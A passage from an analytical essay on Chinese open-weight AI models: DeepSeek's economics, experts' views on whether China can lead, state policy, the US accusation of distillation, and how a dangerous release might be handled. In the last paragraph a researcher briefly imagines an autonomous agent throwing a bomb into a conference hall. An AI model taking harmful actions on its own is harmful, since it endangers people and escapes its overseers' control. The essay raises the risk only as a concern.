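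Selling tokens can be very profitable once a model exists. In February 2025 DeepSeek published an analysis in which R1's service brought in $562,027 on an average day at a 545% profit margin. That margin is relative to cost, so the service cost about $87,000 a day and profit was about 84% of revenue. But customers can't typically have paid that much per day, because Sacra puts DeepSeek's revenue for all of 2025 at about $7 million, which R1 would have earned in under two weeks at that rate. The margin also leaves out the research and training that produced the model.

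DeepSeek's difficulty is that any host can sell the same model without sharing those costs. Yuan Chuanxi reports that some Chinese developers now write licences that entitle them to a share of commercial users' revenue. In AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, Wang Tiezhen, who used to work with Asian developers at Hugging Face, discusses other possible sources of income, including training models further for customers and helping them run models efficiently.

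Immediate income probably isn't the main reason to release weights. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses Hugging Face data and an economic model of developers' choices to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. Longer-term considerations have to make up the rest. Liang's reported priorities fit this. He had little interest in consumer products, even considered shutting down DeepSeek's, and wanted to put most of the company's resources into research.

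Few open developers can wait as long as DeepSeek. In DeepTech's *对话前Hugging Face王铁震* (2026), Wang asks whether this is the darkest hour for open models. Closed developers with lower costs are moving into the cheap, good-enough part of the market where open models did best, and running the largest open models now requires renting a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Wang now works for Inferact, which makes open models easier to run, so he has an interest in their survival. He advises open developers to stop chasing benchmark rankings and work out how to make money.

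## What open models mean for China and the United States

A company that gives away its model may struggle to recover the cost, but its country can still gain if the rest of the world builds on that model. Li has said little about this kind of gain. When he compares China and the United States in public, he talks mostly about chips and young researchers.

### Li on followers and leaders

At the end of the AGI-Next panel in January 2026, Li asked what it would take for "us" to move from "followers today to leaders in the future," in ChinaTalk's translation. He assumed that China was still following. The reason he had suggested earlier was that developers chasing general ability may have given exploration less priority. Now that they were catching up, he expected Zhipu and Qwen to have their own "Claude moments" in 2026. Speaking to a room full of open developers, he also praised Anthropic,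 a closed developer, as an inspiration for China because it had concentrated on business customers, coding and agents.

His remedy was more computing power. He closed the panel by appealing for money and chips so that young researchers could experiment for three to five years and China might produce "three to five of its own Ilyas". He meant Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. Geopolitechs instead reports that he hoped for only one Sutskever and asked for patience as well as chips.

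The December 2025 instalment of the quarterly series on Zhang Xiaojun's podcast opens with a very similar appeal. A speaker, probably Li, says that a major purpose of the programme is to urge Chinese technology companies to buy more chips for young researchers. This comes from a machine transcript, which doesn't label the speaker.

These appeals do not depend on Chinese models being open, and Li is not known to have presented open release as China's way to take the lead.

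### What his guests expected of China

The participants in the January 2025 discussion said more about the two countries. Li's firm, Shixiang, compiled the notes and so chose what to include. According to the introduction, which Cosmia Nebula reproduces in Chinese, the notes do not represent any particular person's or institution's position.

One participant suggested that the future balance between the two countries might depend on how well Chinese teams could get results from less computing power. Another thought Chinese teams had little choice but to do this, because restrictions kept them from simply adding hardware. One participant estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 older Nvidia A100 chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s, and could have done better with 100,000 or 200,000.

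The same notes contain two reasons why using chips efficiently may not be enough. First, a team with only 100 chips probably can't develop a new method, because each trial takes too long. Second, many techniques that save computing power on 2,000 chips don't work on 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more, so a team used to working with few chips would have to relearn some things if it got many.

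Another participant predicted that AI would become fiercely competitive once China broke through, as other technologies blocked by the United States had. The original Chinese uses 卷, slang for a contest in which rivals exhaust themselves for little gain. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* translates this as "fierce competition", which loses the suggestion of wasted effort. The participant's only evidence was DeepSeek, but later events fit the prediction well. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion from July 2026, staff writer Lily Ottinger said that even the delivery company Meituan had its own foundation model. Her colleague Jordan Schneider said that Zhipu's shares had fallen 45% in a month and partly blamed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.

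But the prediction only covers what happens after a breakthrough. It gives no reason to expect one in advanced chipmaking, where China depends on machines it can't yet replace.

### Four answers about Chinese leadership

In his last question to the AGI-Next panel, Li asked for the probability that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, or between January 2029 and January 2031. This was close to the notes' point that the next contest would be over who proposes the next method. Because he asked about a single company, open or closed, China could supply most of the world's open models and still not have the most advanced company.

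Only Lin Junyang gave a number for the chance, 20%, which he called "already very optimistic". He thought the United States had between ten and a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said American developers also put much of their computing power into next-generation research, while his own team used most of its share to meet existing commitments. Lin saw some hope in designing models and chips together, and regretted having missed an earlier opportunity to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team had asked him whether models would still use the transformer, their basic architecture, three years later. He wouldn't commit to an answer, but models were still using it in 2024.

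In the Geopolitechs version, Li then asked Lin whether he was afraid of the "widening compute gap". The premise that the gap is widening is again Li's. Lin answered that nobody in his field could allow themselves to be afraid, and that he would be content not to be the best in the world if his models were useful.

Yao Shunyu thought the probability that a Chinese company would take the lead was "quite high" but gave no figure. He argued that China quickly reproduces what others discover and often improves on it, as it did with electric cars. To lead, it would need to overcome its dependence on foreign lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. It would also need business customers willing to pay, at home or abroad, and more people willing to take risks on unproven methods. But when Li asked him earlier which company was most likely to lead the development of a new method in 2027,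 Yao named OpenAI. The two answers are compatible if a Chinese company takes the lead by improving on a method invented elsewhere.

Neither Yang Qiang nor Tang Jie gave a probability. Yang compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States but later produced world-leading Chinese products such as WeChat. He was more hopeful about consumer products than about selling to businesses. Tang acknowledged a gap in research but saw younger Chinese researchers taking more risks, and he wanted the government to help free people like Lin from routine delivery work.

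Tang had been gloomier in his keynote, where he said that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because most American models were closed, and that Chinese developers were releasing open models partly to make themselves feel good. His point applies to rankings of open models, where China can fill the top places while its strongest competitors aren't listed.

In neither translation did any of the four name open release as a condition for leading. Their conditions were mostly chips, money and people.

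Li told the panel that each leading developer's computing power grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a gap of ten to a hundred times in computing power equals one to two years of growth. Chinese models trail by months, so something else must be making up much of the difference. The notes' tenfold saving for followers would be enough, but it doesn't extend to the search for a new method. The calculation is rough, since no single developer can use a whole country's chips, but it shows how Lin can doubt that China will lead even though Chinese models are close behind.

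### Spreading influence by giving models away

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3's weights in July 2026 was the most prominent test of the notes' optimism about Chinese engineering. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, calls K3 the largest open-weight model to date. Aqib Zakaria, another ChinaTalk writer, said the release had disproved the belief that the United States was pulling further ahead. Schneider was less impressed, and pointed out that K3 was still weaker than Anthropic's Mythos at hacking.

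K3 also served a second purpose, whether or not Moonshot intended it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, argues that open release creates a feedback loop. Cheap models that anyone can alter attract users, their use leads to improvements, and the improvements attract more users. By March 2026, people had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than for any other model family.

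The Chinese government supports this approach. China Electronics News (2026) quotes the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan as calling for progress on an "open-source system", and reports that Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang have their own policies. An industry ministry official said that China's national-level AI open-source community had more than 11 million users and hosted over 70,000 models. Hugging Face, an American company's site, hosts more Qwen derivatives than that, so China's open developers still rely heavily on it to reach the world. The plan's quoted wording covers open source in general and doesn't commit any developer to releasing weights.

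Days after K3 appeared, Xi Jinping spoke in favour of openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about what he meant. Zakaria suspected that some developers wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to. Ottinger thought Xi was reassuring Chinese researchers, many of whom believe in open source and may fear a crackdown like the one on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Irene Zhang thought the passages on inclusiveness were meant for developing countries, and noted that Xi had not explicitly called closed models bad. Schneider recalled that Xi had also promised openness at Davos in 2017, only weeks before China began a campaign of economic pressure on South Korea. The speech is good evidence of China's current policy, but that policy could change.

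American policymakers have no equivalent company to rely on. Meta has moved from Llama to closed models, including Muse Wonder, which it introduced in October 2026, but other American companies still release weights. Brand and Lambert counted Google's Gemma 4 among the notable open releases of spring 2026, and Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model. By his estimate, Ergo trailed the best closed models by about six months, while Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed them by three. The main contest is still the one *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) describes, between Chinese open models and American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

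### Who gains from a free model

Schneider argued that a country can influence what other people build without getting the most out of AI. He imagined Chinese open models becoming so good that nobody could earn much from developing a model. The rest of the world would still have about ten times as much computing power as China, he said, and could run ten times as many agents. It would also stop paying closed developers the share of their prices that funds research. On this view, Chinese open models would be worth most to whoever has the most chips, currently the United States and its partners.

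The argument is strong, but it assumes that somebody keeps improving the models. Zakaria objected that if customers settle for a cheap open model, both closed and open developers may earn too little to pay for the next one. Schneider conceded that progress would probably slow. He also thought the shortage of chips would hurt Chinese developers both when they train a model and when they try to serve enough customers to pay for it.

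Open models can still be expensive for poorer countries. Irene Zhang noted that K3 cost more to use than earlier Chinese open models. Schneider replied that this wouldn't matter once the weights were out, but running them still takes expensive machines. Zakaria estimated that running K3 takes about a dozen chips and a couple of million dollars.

China's shortage of chips may be easing. Alvin Wang Graylin, in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, calls it "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese developers still want more advanced chips, he writes, but have reorganised their work around the shortage. Huawei has designed a system that links up to 8,192 of its own processors. A lack of chips is therefore less likely to stop Chinese developers from following, but this does little to address Lin's complaint that they have too few chips left over for exploration.

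### The quarrel over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

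The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, cutting off access to American models should make the lag much longer. Until someone manages to do that, release dates and benchmark scores can't settle the question, because they don't show where a model's training data came from.

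Participants in Li's discussion had talked about distilling OpenAI's models as an ordinary engineering choice. One thought that distilling other companies' models well could be a viable business. The published points do not cover whether the owners of those models would agree. Li's firm owns part of DeepSeek, so he would have an interest in the matter, but he has made no known comment on the American accusation.

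### Safety and dangerous releases

In the January 2025 notes, a participant said that DeepSeek would need to consider safety to win lasting acceptance in Europe and America, and that Anthropic had already spent a lot of time on it. The Chinese word, 安全, can mean safety or security. Schneider and colleagues translated it as "security", but the comparison with Anthropic suggests that the participant meant safety.

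American developers use Chinese models heavily on OpenRouter, which suggests they haven't waited for proof that the models are safe. Governments may be harder to persuade. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) mentions reports that the Trump administration has considered banning Chinese models outright.

A more serious problem is what happens if a Chinese developer is about to release the weights of a model that can do great harm. ChinaTalk's writers considered three possibilities:

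- The developer releases it as usual, and the government reacts only afterwards.
- The government has the model tested first and lets selected companies repair their software, as Anthropic did with Mythos in its Project Glasswing.
- The state takes the model for its own use and allows only a weakened version to go public. Schneider, Ottinger and Zakaria each gave this a 15% chance.

Beijing could almost certainly stop a release that it knew to be dangerous, but it may not know in time. Zakaria said that Chinese regulators don't appear to test for hacking or biological capabilities, so they would depend on a warning from the developer. Irene Zhang agreed that the formal rules don't require such tests, but thought the internet regulator was probably in close enough contact with developers to have some idea of what their models could do. Ottinger, who had visited several developers, was less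 reassured. Her impression was that they would make their models only as safe as the law required, because they were short of computing power.

Testing first would also be difficult to organise. Chinese technology companies are bitter rivals, and many build models of their own, so a developer would have to show its best work to competitors. It would lose sales with each week of delay, and officials might keep extending the tests to avoid taking responsibility for the release.

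Moonshot's launch of K3 offers a possible safeguard. The company first sold access through its own service and promised to release the weights about ten days later. A developer can still withdraw a model during such an interval, but can't recall copies once people have downloaded them. Ottinger wondered whether the delay showed that developers were thinking more about risk. It could just as well have been a way to earn money before other hosts could offer the same model.

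Li has made no known statement about the misuse of open weights. The closest he came was at AGI-Next, when Lin said he worried less about models saying something wrong than about them doing something wrong, and imagined one throwing a bomb into a conference hall. Lin was talking about agents that act on their own, not about people misusing a model they have downloaded. Li didn't follow up on this, and next asked Lin where self-learning would produce its first breakthroughs.
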